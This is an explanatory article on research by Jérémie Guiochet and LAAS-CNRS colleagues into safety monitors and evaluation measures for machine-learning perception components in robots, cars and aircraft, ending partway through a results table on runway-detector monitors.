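# Jérémie Guiochet on assessing and certifying machine-learning components in critical systems

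## Why testing and verification before deployment are not enough

Self-driving cars, drones and surgical robots often rely on neural networks to interpret camera images. Engineers call the component that turns sensor signals into an estimate of the surroundings the perception function. If it misses a pedestrian, the software that depends on it plans as though the road were clear. Dependability, the engineering discipline concerned with whether people can justifiably trust a system's service, has decades of methods for ordinary software. It is much less clear that those methods work for a component trained on example images, and certification authorities need to know whether they do before they can approve such a component for an aircraft or a car.

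Jérémie Guiochet, one of the researchers working on that problem, is professor of computer science at the University of Toulouse and a member of the dependable computing and fault tolerance group at LAAS-CNRS, a laboratory of the French national research centre. His LAAS-CNRS page lists three lines of research: risk analysis and the safety arguments that engineers build on it, monitors that check an autonomous system while it runs, and testing in virtual worlds. The publications that LAAS-CNRS lists for him up to 2020 mostly concern robots and safety arguments. Learned perception appears in 2021, with a paper on emergency landing for drones over cities and a benchmark of monitors for image classifiers. Most of this work is joint, often with a doctoral student or colleague as first author. The earlier work on robots shaped what the group later expected of a neural network.

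### From a hazard to a safety rule

*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis that Guiochet supervised with Hélène Waeselynck, sets out four means of making a system dependable. Fault prevention keeps faults out through disciplined design and standard components. Fault removal finds faults by testing or mathematical proof and corrects them. Fault forecasting estimates which faults may occur and what harm they would do. Fault tolerance keeps the service acceptable despite the faults that remain. The first three happen largely before deployment, whereas fault tolerance has to work during operation. Mathilde Machin, Guiochet and colleagues explain in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* (2014) that they rely on fault tolerance because the software of autonomous systems is so complex that zero faults is hardly attainable.

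For fault tolerance, the group uses safety monitors, components that check the system while it runs and trigger a corrective action when they detect danger. The monitors are separate from the main control software, so that an error there does not spread to them, and engineers keep them simple enough to be highly reliable. Deciding on the monitors' rules is the hard part, and the group built SMOF, its safety monitoring framework, to derive them systematically. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, the group has applied the method to a factory robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock.

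SMOF starts with a hazard analysis. Analysts go through a model of the robot's task and apply guide words such as "no" or "other than" to each element to identify possible deviations. For example, they use "other than" to ask what would happen if the operator loaded the wrong map. For the airport robot, which measures the brightness of runway lamps, Masson counts 1,623 deviations. These reduced to ten hazards, of which a monitor could address four. The analysts then restate each of those four as an invariant, a logical condition on quantities that the monitor can observe.

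Take a mobile robot in a factory, an example from the group's survey of the field, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. The objective in plain language is that the robot must not collide with a human. The corresponding rule compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, which a laser measures. By ordinary mechanics, a robot at speed v whose brakes guarantee a deceleration a needs v²/2a to stop, so for a stationary obstacle at distance d the condition is

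d > v²/2a.

SMOF adds a margin m to cover the time the monitor needs to detect the problem and react. Once d falls to v²/2a + m, the robot is in a warning state and the monitor applies the brakes. The threshold must be larger for moving obstacles. Sterela, the airport robot's manufacturer, computed its threshold for a pedestrian approaching at 5 km/h.

A model checker, a program that exhaustively explores the states of a model, then confirms that no path leads from a warning state to a catastrophic one. It also checks that the rules leave the robot able to work, since a robot with its brakes permanently on would be safe but could do nothing useful. By default, SMOF requires that every non-catastrophic state stay reachable from every other. When Masson tried to keep the airport robot out of prohibited zones with a full stop as the only intervention, no set of rules passed both checks, because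 a robot that halts at the edge of a zone stays there until a human moves it. Relaxing the reachability requirement produced a usable rule.

### Where the method breaks down

The laser rule works because safety depends on distance, which the laser measures directly. Distance alone was not enough for the airport robot. Its light sensor has to pass 15 to 20 cm above the runway lamps, on an arm that must never hit a person, and the two lasers near the ground could not distinguish a low lamp from a tall human. Another laser scanner on the arm let the monitor infer an obstacle's height from the combined readings. Height was enough in this case, assuming that low obstacles do not move.

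Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. Simple laser readings are not enough to tell the two apart. A rule that stops the car for every object would be safe in the narrow sense, but it would badly reduce the car's availability, meaning its readiness to deliver its service. A camera image contains the distinction, but nobody can write a usable formula over raw pixel values that is true exactly when a person is in front of the car. Only a learned model extracts that information well enough.

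So the monitor has to check the neural network itself, through its inputs, internal activations or outputs. Traditional monitors check a system's decisions and often assume the perception function's estimate is correct. A second sensor, such as a lidar (a scanning laser), can still help by measuring distances that reveal geometrical errors in the image analysis. However, Ferreira and colleagues limit this to tasks with a geometrical component, which excludes deciding what kind of object is ahead.

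### Four reasons for distrusting offline assurance

Drawing on earlier reviews of machine-learning safety, Ferreira and colleagues give four reasons why engineers cannot verify the network thoroughly before deployment and then trust it as they trust a laser. They submitted the survey in July 2022, but their reasons do not depend on how accurate models were then.

One reason is the lack of a well-defined specification. Verification checks a system against written properties. Developers of a pedestrian detector fit a network to labelled images instead of writing a definition of a pedestrian, so a theorem prover has no statement to prove about pedestrians in general. Testing is less affected because a human can label each test image, but the labels define what is correct only for those images.

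The models are also opaque, which makes faults hard to remove. Masson describes fault removal in three steps: verification reveals a violation, diagnosis identifies the fault that caused it, and correction removes that fault. With a neural network, the tester may find a violation but be unable to diagnose it. If the network misses a pedestrian, there is no faulty line of code to find. Retraining it on that image may change how it handles other images, so earlier test results are weak evidence of how the retrained network will behave.

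The input space is also too large to test exhaustively. Every critical system has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it is meant to work, and Ferreira and colleagues hold that validating a perception function over a complete ODD is impossible. A standard image classifier takes 150,528 input values. At 256 levels each, the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because nearly all of those images are noise. But nobody can list the ones that are not noise, so testers have to sample. Field trials are expensive and cover few situations. Simulated trials, which Guiochet's testing research relies on, are valid only as far as the simulation represents reality.

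When engineers cannot prove a component correct, they can sometimes settle for one that signals its own failures. A classifier outputs a confidence score with each answer, but the raw score cannot serve as this signal because the classifier can be overconfident. *Towards safety monitoring of ML-based perception tasks of autonomous systems*, an earlier paper on the same problem, warns that such models can be wrong even at 99% confidence.

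Some of these reasons look more permanent than others. Better analysis tools might reduce opacity, and better-calibrated scores might reduce overconfidence, but the missing specification seems much harder to fix. The survey's strongest claim, that learning from examples prevents formal safety guarantees, is based on this last problem and is too strong if taken literally.

### What formal verification proves about a neural network

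Researchers do prove theorems about neural networks, and have run an annual competition for the programs that do it since 2020. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the general problem compactly. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a desired property ψ of the output, the verifier must establish that

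for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

The most widely studied case is local robustness. Here X is the set of all inputs within a small distance ε of one known image x₀, and ψ requires the network to give all of them the correct class of x₀. A typical verifier computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs over the whole of X. If the bounds are tight enough, the proof is finished. If not, the verifier splits the problem, for instance into the cases where a given neuron is on or off, and computes the bounds again. For networks built from the common ReLU neuron, the problem is NP-complete, and splitting can take exponentially long in the worst case.

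*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes results for networks trained to be easier to prove correct. They are small convolutional networks that sort CIFAR-10 images, each 32 by 32 pixels, into ten classes. "Proved correct" means that the verifier established that the network gives the right class for every permitted change to the image.

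| Network and permitted change per pixel value | Correct on test images | Proved correct | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide CNN-7, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CNN-7, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

A change of 2/255 is less than one per cent of the brightness range. Even so, the wider network is noticeably harder to verify, though slightly more accurate. The network trained for the larger changes classifies barely more than half the images correctly.

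Network size still limits verification, but larger networks are becoming verifiable. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof on a network with 19 convolutional layers, close to the widely used ResNet-18, again for 32-by-32 images, after spreading its weights over two graphics processors to save memory. The 2026 competition also included problems on a classifier with 138 million parameters and on a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO. Applied projects can use far smaller networks. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), on a space application, uses networks with a single layer of ten neurons, for which the verifier always reaches a conclusive answer.

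A different kind of gap separates robustness from recognition. For a pedestrian detector, ψ is easy to write because it only requires the output to be "pedestrian". But X would have to be the set of all images that show a pedestrian, and nobody has a formal description of that set. Local robustness instead uses small neighbourhoods around photographs that humans have already labelled. If the same person takes one step to the left or puts on a darker coat, many pixel values change by far more than 2/255, and the new image falls outside the neighbourhood. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) raises a related problem, that most verifiers handle one neighbourhood at a time, while designers want to know about all the relevant ones.

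A traffic-sign benchmark in the competition illustrates what can go wrong outside the neighbourhoods. One of its networks classifies 96.45% of German test signs correctly but only 81.50% of Chinese ones, even after its developers removed the sign classes that the two countries do not share. Robustness proofs around the German images, however many, would not have revealed that drop.

Verifiers can work with more meaningful sets than pixel noise, which is probably the best reply to the survey. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which X contains views of an indoor object from camera positions displaced by around a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a second neural network generates distorted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks the classifier on all of them. These distortions are closer to a real change in conditions, but the guarantee covers only those the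 second network can generate, and somebody would still have to show that they match what a camera will record in use.

ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that give aircraft turn advice to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft. Because those inputs have physical meaning, engineers could write ten properties that cover whole ranges of flight situations and that verifiers can check. As with the laser rule, proof works when the safety requirement can be written in terms of the input. The survey's claim therefore holds in a narrower form. Formal guarantees for learned components exist, and stability under small disturbances is useful against sensor noise or tampering, but no available proof establishes that a camera-based network will recognise the next pedestrian it encounters.

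A run-time monitor has an easier task in one respect, because it has to judge only the current image and needs no description of all pedestrians. But the correct answer is usually unavailable during operation too, which Ferreira and colleagues call the oracle problem, so the monitor must infer from indirect signs whether the network is wrong. Much of the research has relied on unfamiliar-looking inputs as the sign, a choice the group disputes.

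## Should a monitor detect unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data a model learned from. Researchers have built many detectors for such inputs because, on average, a network does well on images similar to its training data and badly on others. But a monitor has to assess each image individually, and a network can get images wrong for quite different reasons.

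### Kinds of dangerous input

In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues sort these reasons into types. A novel object belongs to none of the model's classes. Their example is a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose network was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street scenes with no class for dogs, so any label the network gives the dog is wrong. Covariate shift, such as fog or noise from a failing sensor, changes how an image looks but not its correct label. In a semantic shift, objects from the model's classes have unusual attributes or appear in unusual arrangements. For example, a pedestrian detector trained on summer images may encounter people in winter clothes, or a car may encounter an overturned truck.

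Adversarial inputs are deliberately manipulated, for example when somebody paints black lines on a road so that the network takes them for lane markings. In-distribution errors are wrong answers on inputs that resemble the training data, for example when a network labels an ordinary test photograph of a frog as a ship.

The type of unfamiliar input affects what the system can do after an alarm. Filtering or a backup sensor may recover an image spoiled by noise, but neither helps with the winter clothes, because that image is already clear. The model cannot give a correct answer for the dog, so the system must manage without one.

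### The model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor's real job is to catch the network's wrong answers, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for it. Let f be the network and Ω(x) the correct answer for input x. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the network is right:

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

An input is out of model scope (OMS) if the network gives a wrong answer for it, whether or not the input resembles the training data. An ideal OMS monitor rejects exactly these inputs. An ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor instead rejects exactly the inputs that don't come from the same distribution as the training data. If engineers train a different network on the same data, the ideal OMS monitor changes because the new network makes different errors, but the ideal OOD monitor stays the same.

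An ideal OMS monitor is not a realistic goal. For a classifier with two possible answers, it would amount to a perfect classifier, because whenever it rejected one answer, the other would be right. The model scope is mainly useful for evaluating monitors, since evaluators can identify the wrong answers on a labelled test set and count how many a monitor rejected.

Guérin and colleagues stress that OOD and OMS are ways of evaluating monitors, and that the monitors themselves need not differ. In both cases, developers typically fit a model of "normal" to the training data and reject whatever deviates from it. In the usual OOD test, a detector should accept every familiar image, even those the network gets wrong, so rejecting one of those errors lowers its score.

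### Why unfamiliarity is a poor proxy

One problem is that the training distribution, D_ID, has no clear boundary. Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and gave them to a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier. Accuracy was 0.937 on the originals and fell to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379 at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. It is unclear at which factor the images leave the training distribution, and the choice affects how useful a detector appears. One that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard 804 correct answers per thousand to stop 196 wrong ones. At factor 4 it would discard 379 to stop 621, which looks like a much better trade.

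Human judgement does not settle which images count as OOD. For one benchmark, two annotators labelled images as OOD, but images that are difficult for people are not necessarily difficult for the network. Another option is to call a set of images OOD when the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen value. Guérin and colleagues accept that this definition is unambiguous, but it applies to whole sets, so a monitor cannot use it to judge a single image.

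Even with an agreed boundary, D_ID and D_f would differ. Networks often generalise, so a good OOD detector would reject some correct answers, such as the ResNet-34's recognition of one of the cats at factor 4. It would also accept some wrong answers, such as the network's label for the unaltered frog. Rejecting a correct answer reduces availability, but accepting a wrong one is worse because the monitor is there to stop such mistakes.

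Novel objects are the most favourable case for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. They are clearly defined as objects whose correct label is missing from the model's list, so the network cannot classify them correctly and rejecting them never discards a correct answer. However, the detector still misses the network's errors on familiar images.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

To measure the gap, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which was possible because they knew which dataset each test image came from. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of house numbers) with nine OOD sets: three of novel objects, three of covariate shift and three of adversarial attacks. Testing these 27 pairings on two network architectures gave 54 scenarios.

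They then scored the perfect detector on the network's errors. Recall is the share of errors that a monitor rejects, and precision is the share of its rejections that are errors. On novel objects, the detector's median recall was below 0.93, so in at least half the tests it let through more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower for covariate shift and adversarial attacks, where the detector also rejected a considerable proportion of correct answers.

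I would not carry the 0.93 over to any real system, because it depends on how many novel images the test contains.

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose a network with 93.7% accuracy classifies 10,000 familiar images and makes 630 errors. If it also receives 10,000 novel images, all of which it must get wrong, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 novel images, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. In both cases it misses the 630 errors on familiar images. Dogs appear in fewer than half the frames that a car's camera records, so the recall of such a detector in use could be far below its recall in the experiment.

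Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors, two that work on the network's internal activations and four that work on its output scores. The rankings depended on whether the monitors had to catch errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, one of the activation monitors, had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD images. A designer who relied on published OOD results could therefore choose the wrong monitor. Where a monitor needed a rejection threshold, the researchers used the one that best balanced precision and recall, so the comparison shows what each monitor could do if well tuned.

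### Leaving the mistakes out of the training data

The OMS view also suggests a change in how developers fit a monitor. Outside-the-Box records the network's activations on the training images and draws the smallest box that contains them. At run time, it rejects an image whose activations fall outside the box. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and the activations for such images tend to be outliers. A few outliers can stretch the box considerably, so that the monitor accepts much more than it should.

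Guérin and colleagues refitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box using only correctly classified training images. Mean recall over the 54 scenarios rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at 0.68 to two decimal places. In a statistical test, the gain in recall was very unlikely to be due to chance, but there was also a slight loss of precision. The improvement is small, but the change takes almost no extra effort. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method for a monitor on a runway detector.

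### How real monitors performed

Real detectors are far from perfect. Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on 79 datasets covering five kinds of OOD data. The monitors were Outside-the-Box; ODIN, which adjusts the network's confidence scores to separate familiar from unfamiliar images; and ALOCC, which tries to reconstruct each image and rejects those that come out very different. Their results were close to random on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect monitor and about 0 for a random one. Ferreira and colleagues note in their survey that the original papers on these methods had reported good results.

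Two years later, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, in *SENA*, cited the benchmark, among other studies, as evidence that OOD detectors reject many correct answers and miss many errors. They presented a monitor designed to catch errors directly. Its developers build a separate monitor for each class, say "cat":

1. They run all the training images of cats through the network, record the activations of the layer before the output, and separate the correctly classified images from the misclassified ones.
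2. From the correct group they keep the most typical activations, about a tenth of the data, as representatives.
3. They compute the distances among the representatives, and the distances between the representatives and the misclassified cats.
4. These two sets of distances overlap. The threshold is α = μ + σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances in the overlap.

When the network classifies a new image as "cat" during operation, SENA computes the average distance between the image's activations and the representatives, and rejects the prediction if that average exceeds α. Nobody has to supply OOD examples or tune the threshold by hand.

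The recorded errors used to set the cat monitor's threshold are cats that the network took for something else. But the monitor runs only when the network answers "cat", so the errors it must catch are other things that the network took for cats. This mismatch may limit how much the recorded errors help.

SENA's developers compared it with four other monitors in 38 experiments, scoring each on how well it detected the network's errors. On novel classes, SENA and Outside-the-Box each had the best MCC in eight of the 16 tests. Under distributional shift, such as blur or changed contrast, Outside-the-Box had the best average rank, and SENA did best in only four of 16 tests. Both monitors raised many false alarms under these shifts. In the adversarial tests, SENA did best in all three on CIFAR-10, and Outside-the-Box did best in all three on SVHN.

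Outside-the-Box came out of work on novelty detection, so these results do not show that designing a monitor around errors makes it better at catching them. A likely reason, given in the SENA paper, is that some misclassified images produce activations very similar to those of correctly classified ones, sometimes closer than the correct ones are to each other. No distance threshold can separate these misclassified images from the correctly classified ones.

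### Evidence from other researchers

Other researchers have proposed the same criterion. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that if a method's stated purpose is to detect a classifier's failures, researchers should score it on how well it detects them. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose detecting the examples that the deployed model cannot predict correctly, whatever the cause.

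Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research communities. They measured the error rate among the answers a monitor accepts, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. The table shows their results on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 for two methods: the network's top confidence score and Mahalanobis distance, a leading OOD method that measures how far an image's activations lie from those of the known classes.

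| Test images | Confidence score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Unseen kinds of a known class | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted, e.g. by noise or blur | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Jaeger and colleagues excluded misclassified familiar images from the new-class tests. The OOD method did better on two of the three new-class tests and worse on all the other tests. Across the study, OOD methods did best mainly on new classes very different from the training data, while simple confidence scores were best or nearly best on familiar images and under covariate shift.

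A network's confidence score can help a monitor detect errors even though networks can be wrong at 99% confidence. A monitor with a threshold only needs errors to score lower than correct answers, which can happen even when all the scores are too high. Choosing the threshold is still difficult. In the SENA experiments, where developers had to set it from training data, the same confidence score had the worst average rank in all three groups of tests. Jaeger and colleagues average over all thresholds, so their results don't show this difficulty.

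In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept that finding out-of-distribution inputs can be a legitimate goal, but argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool for it. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish a dog from a cat, so its activations for the two overlapped. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with a score of 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing.

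Part of their criticism is weaker under the OMS criterion. They count it as a failure when a detector flags an ambiguous but familiar image, although a monitor that looks for errors may be right to reject it. The dog is a failure under both criteria, because the network classifies it as a cat and the monitor detects nothing unusual. Changing the criterion exposes that error but gives the monitor no new information to detect it.

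Li and colleagues also question whether detection is the right response to covariate shift. It is often better for a network to classify noisy images correctly than to flag them, and the two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give uncertain predictions on a set of outlier images, a popular way to improve OOD detection, its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

### The case for detecting unfamiliar inputs

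Engineers who have to justify a system's safety need evidence for relying on its answers, as well as correct answers. The group's complaint that OOD detectors reject correct answers assumes that only correctness matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) starts from the premise that safety claims apply only within the operational design domain, and uses OOD detection to signal when the system has left it. Suppose a network that engineers tested only in clear weather recognises a pedestrian in fog. The answer is right, but no test result supports trusting the next one. Rejecting the answer makes the system somewhat less available, which a cautious engineer might well accept.

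OOD detection also becomes more valuable as networks improve. In the earlier illustration, with 100 novel images among 10,000 familiar ones, the perfect detector caught 14% of the errors. If the network's accuracy on familiar images rises from 93.7% to 99.9%, it makes only ten errors on them, and the same detector catches 100 of 110, or 91%. Ferreira and colleagues similarly concede in their survey that monitoring inputs alone is effective when the operational design domain is clearly defined and the network is reliably free of errors inside it. The dispute is therefore partly about how accurate perception networks are in their intended conditions, which will differ between applications.

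In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) write that OOD detection works reasonably well in practice, and they prove that it is learnable in several cases where earlier theoretical results had been pessimistic. Dario and colleagues note that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has stressed the need for OOD detection, and their own three-part scheme restores a role for OOD monitors as checks on the input alone.

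Guérin and colleagues want test sets to include unfamiliar images, with the monitor scored on whether it rejects the network's wrong answers. That seems the right way to compare monitors wherever labels exist, but it does not settle what to do with an answer that is correct for poor reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term "out-of-model-scope" for that problem. In that paper, an input is out of scope when the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features its final stage relies on, and the system should discard the prediction even if it is accurate.

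## Measuring what a monitor gains and what it costs

Precision and recall count every wrong answer equally. For a car that reads road signs, mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit. Alarms also have consequences, which depend on how the system reacts. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) therefore score a monitor by its effect on the whole system. They propose three measures: Safety Gain, the danger the monitor removes; Residual Hazard, the danger that remains; and Availability Cost, the useful service lost.

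### Returns and the three formulas

Suppose the network f produces an estimate from a camera image x. The system acts on the estimate, and the world passes through a series of states until the episode, such as a drive, ends. Engineers give each state a safety reward, which comes from the hazard analysis and is very low for a collision, and a mission reward, which measures progress with the task. The safety return R^S(x) is the sum of the safety rewards of all the states that follow the estimate, and the mission return R^M(x) is the sum of their mission rewards.

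A monitor m changes what follows, because the system acts differently after an alarm. Guerin and colleagues compare the network alone (f), the network with its monitor (f, m), and an ideal function f* that always gives the correct estimate. They average over all the inputs in the operational design domain, weighted by how likely each one is:

Safety Gain = average of [R^S with (f, m) − R^S with f]

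Residual Hazard = average of [R^S with f* − R^S with (f, m)]

Availability Cost = average of [R^M with f − R^M with (f, m)]

When the first two are added, the return of the monitored system cancels out:

Safety Gain + Residual Hazard = average of [R^S with f* − R^S with f].

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored network, which doesn't depend on the monitor. Any danger the monitor fails to remove therefore counts as Residual Hazard. If the monitor's alarms do more harm than good, Safety Gain is negative and Residual Hazard exceeds the original hazard.

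Nobody can compute these averages exactly, so Guerin and colleagues approximate them in two ways. They replace the true returns with a simpler scoring rule, because engineers cannot predict everything that will follow from an estimate. They also average over a labelled test set instead of the whole operational design domain, since engineers don't know the domain's exact boundaries or the correct answer for every input in it. The results apply to real use only if the test set is representative.

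Under the simplest scoring rule, the safety return is 0 when the system accepts a wrong answer and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 when it rejects a correct answer and 1 otherwise. Safety Gain is then the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a wrong answer. Residual Hazard is the share on which it accepts a wrong answer, and Availability Cost is the share on which it rejects a correct one. Dividing Safety Gain by the network's error rate gives the monitor's recall. Safety Gain cannot be negative under this rule because a rejection is always safe.

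### What a false alarm costs a car

The choice of scoring rule can matter a great deal. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. A YOLOv5 object detector looks for pedestrians, and the car brakes if it finds one in a danger zone ahead. The car also stops if the monitor raises an alarm, which it does when the image has too little contrast or when detections are inconsistent from one frame to the next. The researchers ran 53 simulations of 220 frames each, with twelve kinds of image fault such as smoke, rain and shifted pixels.

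| Scoring rule | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Under the first rule, the monitor catches about three quarters of the errors and raises false alarms in only 6.5% of frames. Under the second, it prevents half the accidents, roughly four out of eight, and reduces availability by 80%. A stop ended the drive in these simulations, so a single false alarm made all the remaining frames unavailable. If false alarms came at random in 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 frames on average.

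Even the second rule favors the monitor, because only a collision with the pedestrian lowers the safety reward. Ferreira and colleagues point out in their survey that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway, where following traffic could hit the stopped car. If the safety reward included those collisions, a needless stop that caused one would lower Safety Gain. Guerin and colleagues observed this kind of harm with a drone's emergency landing system, where Safety Gain was sometimes negative because the monitor rejected a good landing zone when there was no other safe one.

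The three measures also leave out processing time and memory. In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues found that the monitors took about 96% of the processing time for each image. One monitor needed almost 100 MB of memory to check a 3.8 MB classifier. The classifier was very small, so the proportions would probably be less extreme for a modern detector.

### Comparison with random rejection

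A monitor can increase its Safety Gain just by rejecting more images. If the network is wrong on a share h of images and the monitor rejects a share q at random, the monitor's expected Safety Gain is q × h. Under the simple scoring rule, q is Safety Gain plus Availability Cost and h is Safety Gain plus Residual Hazard, so anyone can use published results to compare a monitor with random rejection.

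In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues used a small image classifier's internal features to monitor it, and reported a Safety Gain of 0.074, a Residual Hazard of 0.251 and an Availability Cost of 0.154. So the monitor rejected 22.8% of the images, and the classifier was wrong on 32.5%. Random rejection at the same rate would also gain 0.074, which means the monitor did no better than chance, but this is hard to see from the three measures alone. The experiment was meant to illustrate the measures, so it did not need a good monitor.

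Residual Hazard has a related weakness, since a monitor that rejects everything reduces it to zero. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish two kinds of risk for classifiers that may decline to answer. Generalized risk is the share of all inputs on which the system accepts a wrong answer, which is Residual Hazard under the simple rule. Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones:

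selective risk = Residual Hazard / (1 − Safety Gain − Availability Cost).

Traub and colleagues prefer generalized risk for comparing methods across all thresholds, and selective risk for telling a user how far to trust an answer the system has accepted. An aircraft that acts on an accepted answer relies on it as that user would, so selective risk matters as well as generalized risk.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) applies the group's three measures to several monitors, including a random one. On driving photographs, the random monitor had a Safety Gain of 0.202, compared with 0.185 for a naive Bayes classifier and 0.193 for a decision tree. These figures are approximate at best, because Safety Gain plus Residual Hazard should be the same for every monitor tested on the same images, but the reported sums range from 0.396 to 0.475.

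### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues apply the three measures to a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Dario is a doctoral student at LAAS-CNRS and the avionics company Thales. The study, published at a pattern recognition conference in Lyon in August 2026, combines three kinds of monitor, each aimed at a different threat.

| Monitor | What it reads | When it rejects an image |
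|---|---|---|
| ODD | The aircraft's position and attitude | A value is outside the specified landing approach |
| OOD | The image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges | One of these is extreme compared with the training images |
| OMS | The network's activations just before its output | They are outside boxes drawn around the activations for correct detections |

The operational design domain (ODD) covers approaches between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4° to either side, with limits on the descent angle and on roll, pitch and yaw. The monitor would get these values from GPS and inertial sensors in operation, but in the experiment they came from the dataset. Like the group's earlier monitors for robots, this one applies explicit rules, which engineers can verify.

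The operational design domain (ODD) monitor runs first, followed by the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor and then the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor. The first two do not need the network's answer, so they can reject an image before the network processes it. The ODD check comes before the OOD check because Dario and colleagues treat the training distribution as part of the ODD, reasoning that developers should collect training data to represent the ODD. The OMS monitor runs last because it needs the network's activations.

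This scheme revises the group's earlier position. Guérin and colleagues, arguing against OOD evaluation, had held that OOD and OMS were ways to evaluate monitors, not kinds of monitor. Dario and colleagues now classify monitors by what they read. An OOD monitor may read only the input and related data, and any monitor that reads the network's activations or outputs is an OMS monitor. Mahalanobis distance and ODIN, which their developers presented as OOD detectors, are therefore OMS monitors under this scheme. Dario and colleagues classify them this way because an unusual activation may come from an unusual image or from the network misinterpreting an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two cases.

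Dario and colleagues still use the earlier criterion in their evaluation, scoring all three monitors on whether they reject the network's wrong answers. Their categories also differ slightly from those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, the agency's guidance distinguishes monitoring of the input, the output and the network's internal representation of the situation. The OMS category combines the last two.

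### Results on ordinary images

The images come from LARD, a dataset of runway views generated largely with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues kept only the 64% of its 12,212 training images that lay inside the ODD. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways, validated it on 1,458 images of five others, and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 70% of the area they cover together. The network is wrong on an image if it misses the runway or reports one that is not there.

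In the table, the last two columns are calculations from the published figures and do not appear in the paper.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Gain from random rejection | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.041 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.039 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.021 | 18.1% |
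| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.070 | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.056 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.055 | 18.0% |
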